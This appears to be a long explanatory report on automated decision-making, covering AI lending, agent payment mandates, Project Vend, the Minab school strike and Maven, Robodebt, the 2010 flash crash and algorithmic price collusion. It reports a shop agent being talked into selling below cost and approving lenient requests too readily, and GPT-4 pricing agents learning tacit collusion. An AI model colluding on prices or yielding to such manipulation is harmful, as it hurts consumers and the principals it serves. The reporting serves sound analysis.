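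Firms do not always make all of their lending decisions themselves. According to the Financial Stability Board, banks build some AI scoring models in-house and buy others, and in some countries smaller institutions develop theirs with outside AI companies. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that a score from an outside agency can count as the decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

Einav, Jenkins and Levin (2013), in *The Impact of Credit Scoring on Consumer Lending*, studied a large car-finance company before and after it adopted automated scoring, and found that the company's profit rose by roughly $1,000 per loan. About half of the gain came from screening out risky borrowers, and the rest from lending more to safe ones. Scoring replaced the judgement of local dealerships whose information varied in quality, so a lender that already has a good scoring model should expect a smaller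 gain from a newer one.

*The Role of Technology in Mortgage Lending* (Fuster, Plosser, Schnabl and Vickery, 2019) compared US lenders that handled mortgage applications online with the rest of the market. The online lenders processed applications about 20 percent faster, after allowing for differences between loans and borrowers, and their loans did not default more often. Borrowers chose their own lender, so unrecorded differences between them may explain part of the result. The study is still good evidence that faster decisions need not be worse, at least for mortgages with standard documents.

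### What a spending mandate fixes in advance

An AI agent is a large language model connected to tools that let it take a series of actions by itself. Shoppers and firms can use agents to find goods, pay for them, haggle over prices or grant refunds. An agent does this under a mandate, which is set before anyone knows the particular purchase and defines what the agent may do.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a technical standard for payments by agents, defines two kinds of approval. A buyer who is present sees the final basket and signs for it, so she is in the loop. If she is absent, she signs a set of limits beforehand and the agent completes a purchase within them, which makes the purchase an automated decision. AP2's *Payment Mandate* specification lets her limit the amount, sellers, cards, dates, number of repeat purchases and total budget. In its worked example, a user allows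 up to $200 at one shop for one hour, and the agent commits $199 there 13 seconds later.

A buyer who leaves out one of these limits may authorize more than she intended. A mandate for $100 a purchase, which the agent may use monthly for a year, permits $1,200 in total unless she also sets a budget. The standard requires ordinary code, not a language model, to check the limits. The merchant verifies that the agent may buy the goods, the payment companies verify that it may pay for them, and the signed records serve as evidence in a dispute. These checks don't establish that the purchase was a good one, so an agent can pass all of them while paying $199 for headphones on sale elsewhere for $120.

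Negotiation gives an agent more discretion. *BazaarBench* (2026), a simulated second-hand market with 100 agents, sets each agent a maximum buying price and a minimum selling price. If one agent may pay up to $300 for a camera and another may accept as little as $200, any price in that range satisfies both mandates, and their bargaining decides how they split the $100 difference. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a similar simulation, users lost money because their agents made mistakes, not because the agents had interests of their own. The paper favours agents that assist people rather than replace them when the stakes are high.

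Few shoppers have yet given an agent such a mandate. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026) reports a survey by Okta, an identity-software company, in which 31 percent of consumers said they were likely to let an agent complete a purchase without review. PYMNTS's *Retailers See AI Shoppers but Still Can't Connect Visits to Sales* puts the share who would let an agent buy on its own at 6 percent, so the results evidently depend on how the question is asked. Walmart lets customers cap an agent's spending at $50, $100 or $200.

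Actual purchases are even rarer. Around Black Friday 2026, agents placed orders at 55 percent of the retailers that the fraud-prevention company Accertify studied, but made well under 1 percent of purchases, according to COINTURK's *AI alışveriş ajanları satışlarda yüzde 1 eşiğini aşamadı* ("AI shopping agents fail to pass the 1 percent mark in sales"). The business magazine Inc. Russia reports that spending through the payment company Stripe's wallet for agents grew almost 80-fold between early September and mid-November, but Stripe gave no absolute sums. Uber reported that agents arranged about 500 of its roughly 320 million trips and orders in the last week of October.

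Financial firms say they have moved faster. In a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 52 percent of respondents from the financial sector reported using AI agents, according to TechCentral's *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026). More than half of those were only running pilots. The article lists fraud detection, customer service and back-office work as uses.

### Tests of agents in business and trading

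The AI company Anthropic let agents run a real shop in its offices. In the first phase, in 2025, the agent lost money, and staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes well below cost. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, better records of stock and costs, and more shops. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. The company attributes much of the improvement to requiring the agent to look up costs and delivery times before quoting either to a customer. Since the models, tools and instructions all changed, it is impossible to tell how much each contributed.

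Anthropic also appointed a second agent as manager to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and the manager granted requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many of its weaknesses, so the manager added little, just as a second detector adds little to a targeting system if it wrongly flags the same targets as the first. Neither agent objected when an employee proposed a contract fixing the price of 400 pounds of onions for January. Another employee had to point out that a 1958 US law forbids such contracts.

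The shop was only partly automated, because Anthropic gave the agent no way to pay suppliers and a person checked each purchase. The customers were mostly Anthropic staff, and many were trying to trick the agent, which made the test harsher than ordinary trade. It was also safer, since nobody meant real harm.

AI agents have made profits in some trading tests but have shown little sign of dependable skill. In *When Agents Trade* (2025), agents traded shares and cryptocurrencies on live markets and often did better than someone who bought and held. But one agent's return on Tesla shares ranged from a loss of 38.72 percent with one language model to a gain of 21.91 percent with another. The test covered so many combinations of agent, model and asset that some would have beaten the market by luck. *LiveTradeBench* (2025), which tested models on US shares and prediction markets, found that a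 high ranking as a chatbot did not imply better trading results. Newer models have since overtaken those used in both tests and might trade better, but it would take a long record to distinguish skill from luck.

Regulators have responded by asking firms to decide when an agent must get human approval. The FSB's draft guidance of June 2026 suggested requiring it for high-risk actions, such as transactions above a set amount. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, the final version calls for closer oversight of higher-risk uses and clear, risk-based triggers for approval, and drops the draft's suggestion that firms treat AI as "synthetic employees". A trigger based on the amount alone would have worked poorly in Anthropic's shop. A $200 threshold would have sent the onion contract, worth about $260, to a person, who would still have needed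 to know the law, and it would have let through any number of $5 refunds.

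## How outdated or wrong data becomes a wrong decision

Targeting software and lending models both rely on records that people made earlier, often for another purpose. An outdated record led to the US missile strike that hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026. People can also misuse an accurate record by treating it as the answer to a question it does not address. Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian welfare scheme Robodebt misused accurate tax records in this way and claimed money from several hundred thousand people. Its central calculation was a simple division, which required no AI.

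### From naval base to school

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab stood on land that had once been part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The New York Times (2026) examined satellite images and found that a fence went up between 2013 and 2016, separating the building from the base. The watchtowers disappeared, three public entrances opened, and a painted sports field and blue and pink walls appeared. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026), citing a Bloomberg investigation, reports that a 2018 image shows playground markings. The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps. US databases continued to list the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

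One American intelligence analyst did notice the changes and recorded them in a digital tool in 2019, but nobody had linked that tool to the official database the military uses to develop targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays the Los Angeles Times, reports that at least two intelligence databases have never been linked to it. The main target database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule. The analyst's note could therefore change the target record only if somebody copied it into the database.

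The Pentagon's no-strike list, a separate register of schools, hospitals and places of worship, might also have protected the building. Wes Bryant, who worked in the Pentagon office responsible for updating the list, said that staff knew it was out of date and that the work stopped when Hegseth cut the office. His account appears in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*.

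Old imagery does not fully explain the mistake. The Decoder cites a report that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. By then the walls were painted and the playground was marked out. If that report is right, even the old imagery showed signs of a school, and no one checked it to see whether the label still fitted.

### The last days before the strike

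Talks between the United States and Iran collapsed shortly before the war, and planners then had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets within days, according to The New Indian Express, which also draws on Bloomberg. The Defense Intelligence Agency passed the Minab site to US Central Command coded as military, and officers there turned the entry into coordinates. When the agency's data are old, intelligence officers are supposed to check them against newer imagery. People briefed on the investigation told the New York Times that it was still unclear why nobody had.

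Three sources told CNN that alerts in the Pentagon's target-development platform repeatedly called for staff to re-verify old intelligence, and that senior officers bypassed them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). US doctrine includes an optional check, called target vetting, of whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is not known whether it carried out this check.

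Staff entered the site into Maven along with other candidate targets, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Work on the target list that had once taken hours took minutes. Officials told Bloomberg that some users expected Maven to flag stale records or contradictions in the intelligence, though it is unclear why they expected this.

The proposed target then went to intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. Confidence in the military label stayed high throughout. Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from any such team reviewed the site.

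Extra reviewers, like extra detectors, add little if they share the same source of error. Suppose five reviewers each have an even chance of spotting an error and each consults different evidence. The error gets past all five about 3 percent of the time (0.5⁵). If all five consult the same wrong record, it gets past them every time. If only one of them looks at fresh evidence, it gets through half the time. The people who reviewed Minab probably fell between these cases, since they included imagery specialists, but they seem to have been much closer to all relying on one record than to checking independently.

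On the first morning of the war, staff at the school had begun calling parents to collect their children when missiles struck the building. Airwars (2026), a London group that tracks civilian casualties, identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. Its stricter minimum is 152, the number of deaths it could corroborate without relying on an Iranian official's list. In April the Minab prosecutor lowered the official toll from 168 to 156, which includes a six-month-old foetus. The Associated Press reconstruction gives Airwars' range as 157 to 168 dead and 95 to 111 injured. Earlier Iranian figures were higher, such as the 175 dead cited in Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026). The prosecutor's revision is a good reason to prefer the lower end.

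### Maven's part in the error

In March, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they attributed to a common human failing in war. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former military officials also blamed people, specifically those who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs to build target lists years in advance. A similar error occurred in 1999, before this technology existed. The CIA used outdated maps to identify what it thought was a Yugoslav arms agency in Belgrade. Military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site, and the resulting air strike hit the Chinese Embassy and killed three people.

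By September, officials familiar with the Pentagon's inquiry had told Bloomberg of three failures: bad intelligence, outdated imagery and over-reliance on Maven. Palantir answered that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and said there was no evidence that its software was at fault.

These accounts are mostly compatible. The officials who blame human-kept data are right about where the error began, because people kept the record and failed to update it. The charge of over-reliance concerns why nobody caught the error afterwards. If Palantir is right that finding bad intelligence was not its job, then the staff who expected Maven to do so were relying on a check that did not exist. After the strike, the company added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these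 had already caught some anomalies. Software could therefore plausibly have caught the Minab error, but this does not show that anyone had asked for such a function beforehand.

The alerts that CNN described complicate this explanation. If the military's own platform warned that data was old, it was reasonable to expect software to do so, and the officers who overrode the warning were at fault. The published accounts do not establish whether the alerts appeared in Maven or elsewhere, or whether the staff who trusted Maven ever saw them. Everyone involved also has an interest in the answer, since Palantir sells the system and a command under investigation benefits if its supplier shares the blame.

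According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a United Nations fact-finding mission reported in September that the United States had relied on inadequately verified intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. None of the American officials made this claim. If it is correct, the old label is only part of the explanation. The mission called the strike reckless, a legal judgment that the US government has not accepted.

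### What the Pentagon has released

The Pentagon has released none of its findings. By June it had acknowledged only that the attack "correlated" with US strikes on the neighbouring base, according to Airwars. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence* that the officer leading the investigation submitted a version of the report in April and that Central Command has held it since. A US official attributed the delay to the need to examine failures that went back years.

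After a notable strike, analysts usually assess the damage in three stages, and in the last they review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. Cohen's sources also said that as of early July nobody had ordered that last stage for Minab. The official replied that the separate investigation was meant to replace it. The sources disputed this, and said that Central Command had let the investigators interview only a handful of officers while other commanders were still choosing targets in Iran. If the sources are right, the lessons from Minab were not reaching those other commanders that week.

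In October, advisers to Hegseth told Pentagon staff that they planned to hold the report until after the 3 November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon said it had "no updates to announce at this time". A House bill would require the Pentagon to submit the final report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completion. On 26 November O'Connor wrote that the findings were still unreleased. In 2021, by contrast, the Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility for a drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul and to give details. Until it does the same for Minab, the account of the targeting process rests largely on anonymous officials.

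### Robodebt and the averaged fortnight

Australia's welfare agency, Centrelink, calculates unemployment benefit by the fortnight. A recipient can earn a small amount before the benefit is reduced, and above that amount it falls by a fixed share of each extra dollar. To know whether it has overpaid someone, Centrelink needs that person's income for each fortnight on benefit, but the tax office collects income figures from employers by the year.

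According to the 2023 report of Australia's Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, Centrelink had long compared the income people reported with their tax records. Staff had treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate, and could ask the employer for the actual pay records. Under Robodebt, software sent the person a letter about the mismatch. If the person did not supply fortnightly figures, the software spread their annual income evenly over the period of employment on the tax record, often the whole year, and calculated a debt from the result. In many cases no official checked the debt before the demand went out.

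Consider someone who earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses her job, and then spends 13 fortnights on benefit with no income. She reports this correctly and owes nothing. Her tax record shows A$26,000 for the year, which averages out at A$1,000 in every fortnight. Let *Y* be annual income, *A* the amount a recipient may earn freely, *t* the share by which the benefit falls, and *n* the number of fortnights on benefit. The system claims

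*n* × *t* × (*Y*/26 − *A*)

With an allowance of A$100 and a reduction of 50 percent, that is 13 × 0.5 × (1,000 − 100), or A$5,850.

The claim would have been the same if she had cheated. In the table, three people each earned A$26,000 in the year, received the full A$500 benefit for 13 fortnights, and reported no income during those fortnights.

| When the person earned the money | Real overpayment | Averaged claim |
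|---|---|---|
| Before going on benefit | A$0 | A$5,850 |
| Evenly through the year | A$5,850 | A$5,850 |
| Entirely while on benefit | A$6,500 | A$5,850 |

An annual total does not show when someone earned the money, so even correct arithmetic could not distinguish these three people. Averaging gives the right answer only when income is steady. People who go on unemployment benefit have usually just had a sharp change in income, so the method was least accurate for the people the government applied it to.

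A recipient who wanted to dispute the figure had to produce the evidence herself. Some debts went back to 2010, so she might need payslips from an employer that had since closed. Centrelink, unlike her, had the legal power to demand those records from employers and banks. The change also made it cheap to pursue people, and the number of cases rose from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week at the peak.

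In 2021 a Federal Court judge, Bernard Murphy, found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, or about A$4,070 each. It had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Some had been overpaid, but an averaged figure could not prove it. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019 and promised refunds in May 2020. It later cancelled the unpaid debts and paid A$112 million in a class-action settlement, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million. The Commission, which called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts.

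### Why the corrections did not reach the decision

People inside and outside the Australian government had identified the fault early. In 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging was not a proper basis for raising debts, but the next year's cabinet proposal did not disclose their advice. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professer who sat on the tribunal for welfare appeals, ruled that an averaged figure did not establish a debt. The department did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. The ruling settled one person's case but did not change the formula.

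The Minab analyst's note and Carney's ruling were both correct and on file, but neither was kept where it would be used in the next decision. A government can therefore truthfully say it has a channel for corrections while the same error continues. A better test is whether a correction changes the record or rule used in the next case, and how long that takes.

In both systems, silence also counted as confirmation. When people did not reply, Centrelink used the averaged figure, although some had moved house, lost their payslips or not understood the letter. Some of Maven's users seem to have taken the lack of a warning as a sign that the intelligence was sound. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 target records are stale, and staff believe that the software catches 90 percent of such records. They will expect it to flag 18, leaving 2 stale records among the other 982, or about 0.2 percent. If the software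 does not look for stale records at all, the true figure is 2 percent. The staff then underestimate the risk tenfold and have less reason to check the records themselves.

High volume makes such assumptions tempting, but it was a bigger obstacle to checking in Robodebt than in the Minab case. If a proper check of one Robodebt case took an officer two hours, 20,000 cases a week would have needed more than 1,000 full-time staff. The scheme saved money by not employing them, so it could not have kept both the check and the savings. A first look at the Minab targets would have taken far less time. If an analyst needed half an hour to compare a record with a recent image and a public map, 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or ten hours for a team of 50. Full vetting takes longer, but half an hour might well have been enough to find a school with its own website. The compressed schedule explains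 why officers felt they had no time to doubt the list, but it is a weak excuse for not checking the oldest entries.

Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged". He warned that AI that merely copies existing military tasks can speed up such errors. He considers checking the result afterwards more important than whether a person or a machine made the decision.

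Newer data would have corrected the Minab record. Some targeting experts want software to compare target lists with services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. That check would probably have caught this school, but it would miss a school that isn't on any public map. Robodebt's debts would have been wrong even with up-to-date tax records, because the scheme needed fortnightly figures.

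In 2021, an experimental US Air Force targeting program was right about 25 percent of the time in real conditions but reported 90 percent confidence, according to Military Times. The general who described the program blamed training data that did not cover the conditions it was used in.

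## What happens when automated systems react to one another

Even with accurate data, two programs that each work as intended can produce an absurd result if they react to each other. The biologist Michael Eisen came across a case in 2011 and described it in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*. A colleague wanted a copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Amazon listed used copies from $35.54 and two new ones, the cheaper for $1,730,045.91.

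Eisen watched the page for days and worked out the rule behind each price. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook reset its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Each full round therefore multiplied bordeebook's price by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

so the price doubled about every three days. A book that starts at $100 costs about $1,080 after 10 rounds and $11,600 after 20. The number of rounds needed to reach the peak of $23.7 million is ln(237,000)/ln(1.268), or about 52. The day after the peak, profnath's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because somebody had noticed, and bordeebook followed.

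Each rule made commercial sense. Profnath wanted to slightly undercut its competitor. Eisen guessed that bordeebook didn't own the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if an order came in, so it needed a margin. Against a rival with a fixed price of $100, profnath would have charged $99.83 and bordeebook $127.06, and both prices would have stayed there. An upper limit in either program would have stopped the spiral, but testing one program against ordinary sellers would not have shown that a limit was needed.

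When two automated pricing systems each set their price as a multiple of the other's, prices climb if the product of the two multiples is above 1 and fall if it is below 1. The same reasoning applies to two armed forces whose warning systems each raise their alert level in response to the other's.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

Financial markets contain thousands of programs that respond to one another's trades. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index fell about 1,000 points, mostly within five minutes, and then recovered most of the loss. No news explained either movement. The standard account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

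Investors were already nervous that day. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, and the firm was selling it to protect shares it owned against a fall in price. Its execution program was set to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, without regard to price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes, compared with more than five hours for an earlier sale of this size by the same firm, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

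Fast traders bought many of the first contracts. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) studied these traders using confidential records of every E-mini trade. Among accounts that bought and sold all day while holding few contracts, it classed the 16 busiest as high-frequency traders. Together, these 16 never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days studied, so they could not absorb a sale of 75,000.

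Once the fast traders had bought about 3,000 contracts, some of them began to sell, often to one another. In a 2014 version of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues called this a "hot potato" effect. In the 14 seconds starting at 2:45:13, the fast traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holding changed by only about 200. A program that sells 9 percent of volume would respond to 27,000 contracts of trading by selling about 2,400 more, even though almost none of that trading came from anyone who wanted to keep what they bought.

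Buyers with longer horizons could not absorb all the selling. During the 13 minutes of falling prices, investors who were reducing their holdings that day sold a net total of about 84,000 contracts, while those who were adding to theirs bought about 50,000. Other traders bought most of the difference. Many of them probably bought cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which carried the fall into the stock market. By 2:45:28 the remaining offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of that morning's level.

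At that moment the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computer paused E-mini trading for five seconds, because further sales would have pushed the price beyond a preset range. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. The exchange then reopened the market with an auction, and prices steadied and soon began to rise. The E-mini had fallen 5.1 percent in 13 minutes, and it rose 6.4 percent in the next 23.

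The pause applied only to the futures, and many individual shares kept falling. Some of the selling came from stop-loss orders, standing instructions to sell once a price drops to a certain level. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 percent above or below those at 2:40. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture went from almost $40 to one cent and back within four minutes.

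### The dispute over the cause

Many people blamed high-frequency traders for the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that these traders had not caused it, and in 2017 they reported that the traders' pattern of buying and selling had not changed as prices fell. The traders' programs, like the booksellers', seem to have operated as they did on any other day.

High-frequency traders' ordinary behaviour could still have made the fall worse. When few offers to buy remain at a given price, a fast trader can sell to the last of those buyers and then offer to buy at a slightly lower price. Kirilenko and colleagues found that on the three days before 6 May, high-frequency traders accounted for 34 percent of all sales that took up a waiting offer, but 55 percent of those that used up the last 100 contracts at a price. In a calm market, this only makes a small price change happen sooner. The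 2014 version of their paper argues that this practice amplified the fall on 6 May. The 2017 version observes only that the traders' sale of about 2,000 contracts shortly before the pause in trading coincided with further large falls.

The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), objected to the emphasis on the mutual fund company because the company made less than 5 percent of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the decline. But that doesn't clear the company, since its program had by then been selling for almost ten minutes into a market with limited capacity to buy.

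Albert Menkveld and Bart Zhou Yueshen give a different account in a paper also titled *The Flash Crash*, using evidence they call suggestive. Traders normally keep prices in different markets aligned by buying in the cheaper market and selling in the more expensive one. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen explains that this trading broke down before the crash, which left the selling company dependent on buyers in a single market. He estimates that the sale cost the company between $98.6 million and $229.8 million more than it should have, and calls the company a victim.

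In 2015 US prosecutors identified another suspect in the crash, Navinder Sarao, who traded from London. They accused him of spoofing, or placing large orders he intended to cancel, to give a false impression of supply. He pleaded guilty to spoofing in 2016. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, examined every order at intervals of a thousandth of a second and found it highly unlikely that he had caused the crash. His orders sat far from the current price, and imbalances between buy and sell orders at that distance had almost no relationship with later price movements. The researchers judged that the large sale and the unsettled market were enough to explain the fall.

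Aldrich and colleagues were less sure that the pause explained the recovery. Reports of trades in a fund that tracks the S&P 500 had been arriving later and later, and when the delay reached 90 seconds, the feed began to mark them as late. Prices recovered immediately afterwards. Traders may have stayed out of the market until they could tell which prices were old. If so, the pause may have been necessary for the recovery but not sufficient. Aldrich and colleagues called this idea preliminary.

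The regulators' explanation has the most support, but nobody can test it by rerunning the afternoon with one program removed. Researchers also don't have the code for the active programs, so they have to infer each program's rules from its orders.

### How programs learn to keep prices high

The booksellers' programs followed fixed rules, but programs can also learn their own pricing rules, and two such programs can learn to keep prices high. Competition law generally forbids firms to agree on prices, but it does not usually forbid each of them to charge a high price independently. It may therefore not cover programs that learn to keep prices high without an agreement.

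Suppose two shops each earn $10 a week while both charge a high price. If one undercuts the other, it earns $16 that week, but the other then cuts its price too, and both earn $6 a week from then on. Let *δ* be the value today of a dollar earned next week. Keeping the price high pays when

10/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 16 + 6*δ*/(1 − *δ*)

which holds when *δ* is at least 0.6. A patient shop therefore leaves its price alone, as long as it expects the other to retaliate. Economists call this tacit collusion.

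A program can discover this by trial and error. In Q-learning, a standard method, it keeps a table with an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the long-run profit from charging price *a* in situation *s*. After each round it updates the entry it has just used:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − *α*) *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α* [*π* + *δ* max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)]

Here *π* is the profit the program has just earned, *s*′ is the new situation, and the maximum is the program's estimate of the value of charging the best price *a*′ there. The learning rate *α* sets how far one round shifts the old estimate. The new estimate is a weighted average of the old one and the sum of the profit just earned and the discounted value of the best next step.

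Suppose the program's estimate of the value of undercutting is $190, with *α* at 0.15 and *δ* at 0.95. It undercuts, earns $16, and ends up in a price war where its best option is worth $150. The new estimate is 0.85 × 190 + 0.15 × (16 + 0.95 × 150), or about $185. The estimate falls even though undercutting brought in the highest profit available that week.

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello, 2020) tested whether two such programs would learn to collude. In the main simulation, each program chose among 15 prices and could see only the prices both had charged in the previous round. There were 225 possible pairs of previous prices, so each program's table had 3,375 entries, one for each price it could choose after each pair. The programs began by trying prices at random and gradually relied more on what they had learned.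 They could not communicate, and nobody had instructed them to cooperate.

On a scale where 0 is the profit under ordinary competition and 100 is the profit of a monopoly, pairs of programs mostly ended up between 70 and 90. In a typical setting, profits fell to 64 with three programs and 56 with four. High prices alone could have meant that the programs had failed to learn how to compete, so the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program cut its price in the next round, and both prices returned to roughly their earlier levels over the following few rounds. This looks much more like a learned punishment for price cuts than a failure to learn.

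Critics have doubted that this would happen in a real market. The programs typically needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle. At one price change a day, 500,000 rounds would take almost 1,400 years, but at one a minute they would take less than a year. A firm could train its program in a simulation first, but it would need a good model of its rival. The simulated market was also unusually stable, with constant costs and no new competitors.

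Whether pricing programs collude also depends on how they learn. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Design on Pricing*, Asker, Fershtman and Pakes changed what the program learns from each round. A standard Q-learner updates only its estimate for the price it charged. If the program also works out what it would have earned at every other price, simulated prices fall close to the competitive level. Calvano and colleagues therefore showed that collusion without communication is possible, but not how often the software that firms buy would produce it.

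### Petrol stations and language models

The best field evidence comes from Germany, where petrol stations must report every price change to a public database and where pricing software became widely available around 2017. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu studied its effects in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2020). They had no list of the stations that used the software, so they counted a station as an adopter if at least two of three measures changed suddenly at about the same time: how often it changed its price, by how much, and how quickly it responded to a rival.

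Margins at adopting stations with local competitors rose by about 9 percent on average, while stations without a competitor had no such gain. The evidence is stronger in areas with exactly two stations, where margins did not change if only one adopted but rose by 28 percent if both did. Better demand forecasting probably does not explain this pattern, because it should also have helped monopolists and stations that adopted alone. Margins started rising only about a year after both stations had adopted, which fits the idea that the programs had to learn.

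Stations that choose to buy software may differ from others in ways that also affect margins. The researchers allowed for this by using adoption across a station's whole brand, which depends less on local conditions. But they could not see the programs' code, so they could not tell whether the programs had learned to punish price cuts or had followed a simpler rule for responding to rivals.

The objection about slow learning doesn't seem to apply to large language models. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had pairs of agents based on GPT-4 set prices in a market like the one Calvano and colleagues used. In each round, an agent read the recent prices, sales and profits along with its own notes, then wrote new notes and chose a price. Within 300 rounds, the agents were charging well above the competitive level.

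Small differences in the instructions had a large effect. Both versions told the agent to maximise long-run profit, but one added that it should not undermine profitability, and the other that a lower price usually sells more units. Prices were higher with the profitability instruction, and the agents' notes more often included concerns about a price war. A manager could write either instruction without thinking of collusion. The study used a 2023 model in a simple market with two sellers, so it is weak evidence about the size of the effect with current models and real customers.

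### RealPage and the use of rivals' data

The main US legal dispute concerns competitors sharing data through pricing software, rather than programs that learn to collude. RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In August 2024 the Justice Department and eight states sued it, alleging that competing landlords gave RealPage confidential data on their leases and that the software used the data to recommend rents to all of them. Landlords could set the program to accept recommendations automatically, which turned decision support into automated decision-making. RealPage replied that landlords were free to reject its recommendations and that it also advised lowering rents.

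In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim found that buildings using pricing software adjusted rents more responsively, raising them in booms and lowering them in downturns. But the pattern of rents was more consistent with coordination than with independent pricing, and Calder-Wang and Kim estimated the extra cost at about $25 a month per apartment.

The Justice Department and RealPage proposed a settlement in November 2025. It bars the software from using competitors' confidential data to calculate rents, and allows RealPage to train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old. The company also agreed to redesign features that had limited rent reductions and to accept a court-appointed monitor, but admitted no wrongdoing. In October 2025, more than two dozen landlords agreed to pay over $141 million in total in a separate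 class action by tenants, including $50 million from Greystar, the largest US apartment manager. Other suits, including those by New Jersey and Maryland, continued after the federal deal.

The settlement deals with shared data. It would not apply to two landlords who each bought a program that learned only from public rents, which is the situation the research on Q-learning describes.

### When many firms use the same model

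Firms that share a model may act alike even when none of them gains from it. In the earlier trading example, a fund halved its holding when a share's typical daily movement doubled. One fund can do this without moving the price much. If a hundred funds use the same formula, they all sell at once and the price falls. The share's daily movements then grow larger, so the funds sell more under the same formula.

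Suppose that after a price fall of 1 percent, these funds sell enough to push the price down by a further *k* percent, and that they respond to each new fall in the same proportion. The total fall is then

1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1/(1 − *k*) percent

With *k* at 0.4, the total is about 1.7 percent. If twice as much money follows the formula, *k* is 0.8 and the total is 5 percent. At 1 or above, the total has no limit, and prices keep falling until someone who does not use the formula buys. Because *k* depends on how many others use the formula, each fund could test it on its own past trades and find it prudent.

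Over a few days in August 2007, many US funds that picked shares by formula lost heavily while the wider market moved little. Khandani and Lo, in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, concluded that at least one large fund had probably sold its holdings in a hurry, which pushed down the prices of shares that other funds owned because their formulas were similar. Those funds then sold as well. The funds had developed their similar formulas independently, from the same data and academic research.

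AI could make such similarities more common. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* that if many firms rely on a few models or data sources, they may take similar positions and react in the same way under stress. It also said that a trading program might learn that turmoil is profitable and act to cause it. The committee did not claim to have observed either effect. Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann, in *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Crises* (2024), add that AI systems would decide to sell much faster than people do, so a crisis that once took days or weeks might unfold in minutes or hours.

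Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee (2025), however, found less herding among language models than among people. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, they gave the models a classic test in which each participant receives a private clue about an asset's value, sees what earlier participants did, and decides whether to trade. The models followed their own clues more often than people had, and copied others less. This is reassuring about one cause of joint selling, but users of the same model can still sell together without any copying if they all receive the same news and the model interprets it identically for each of them.

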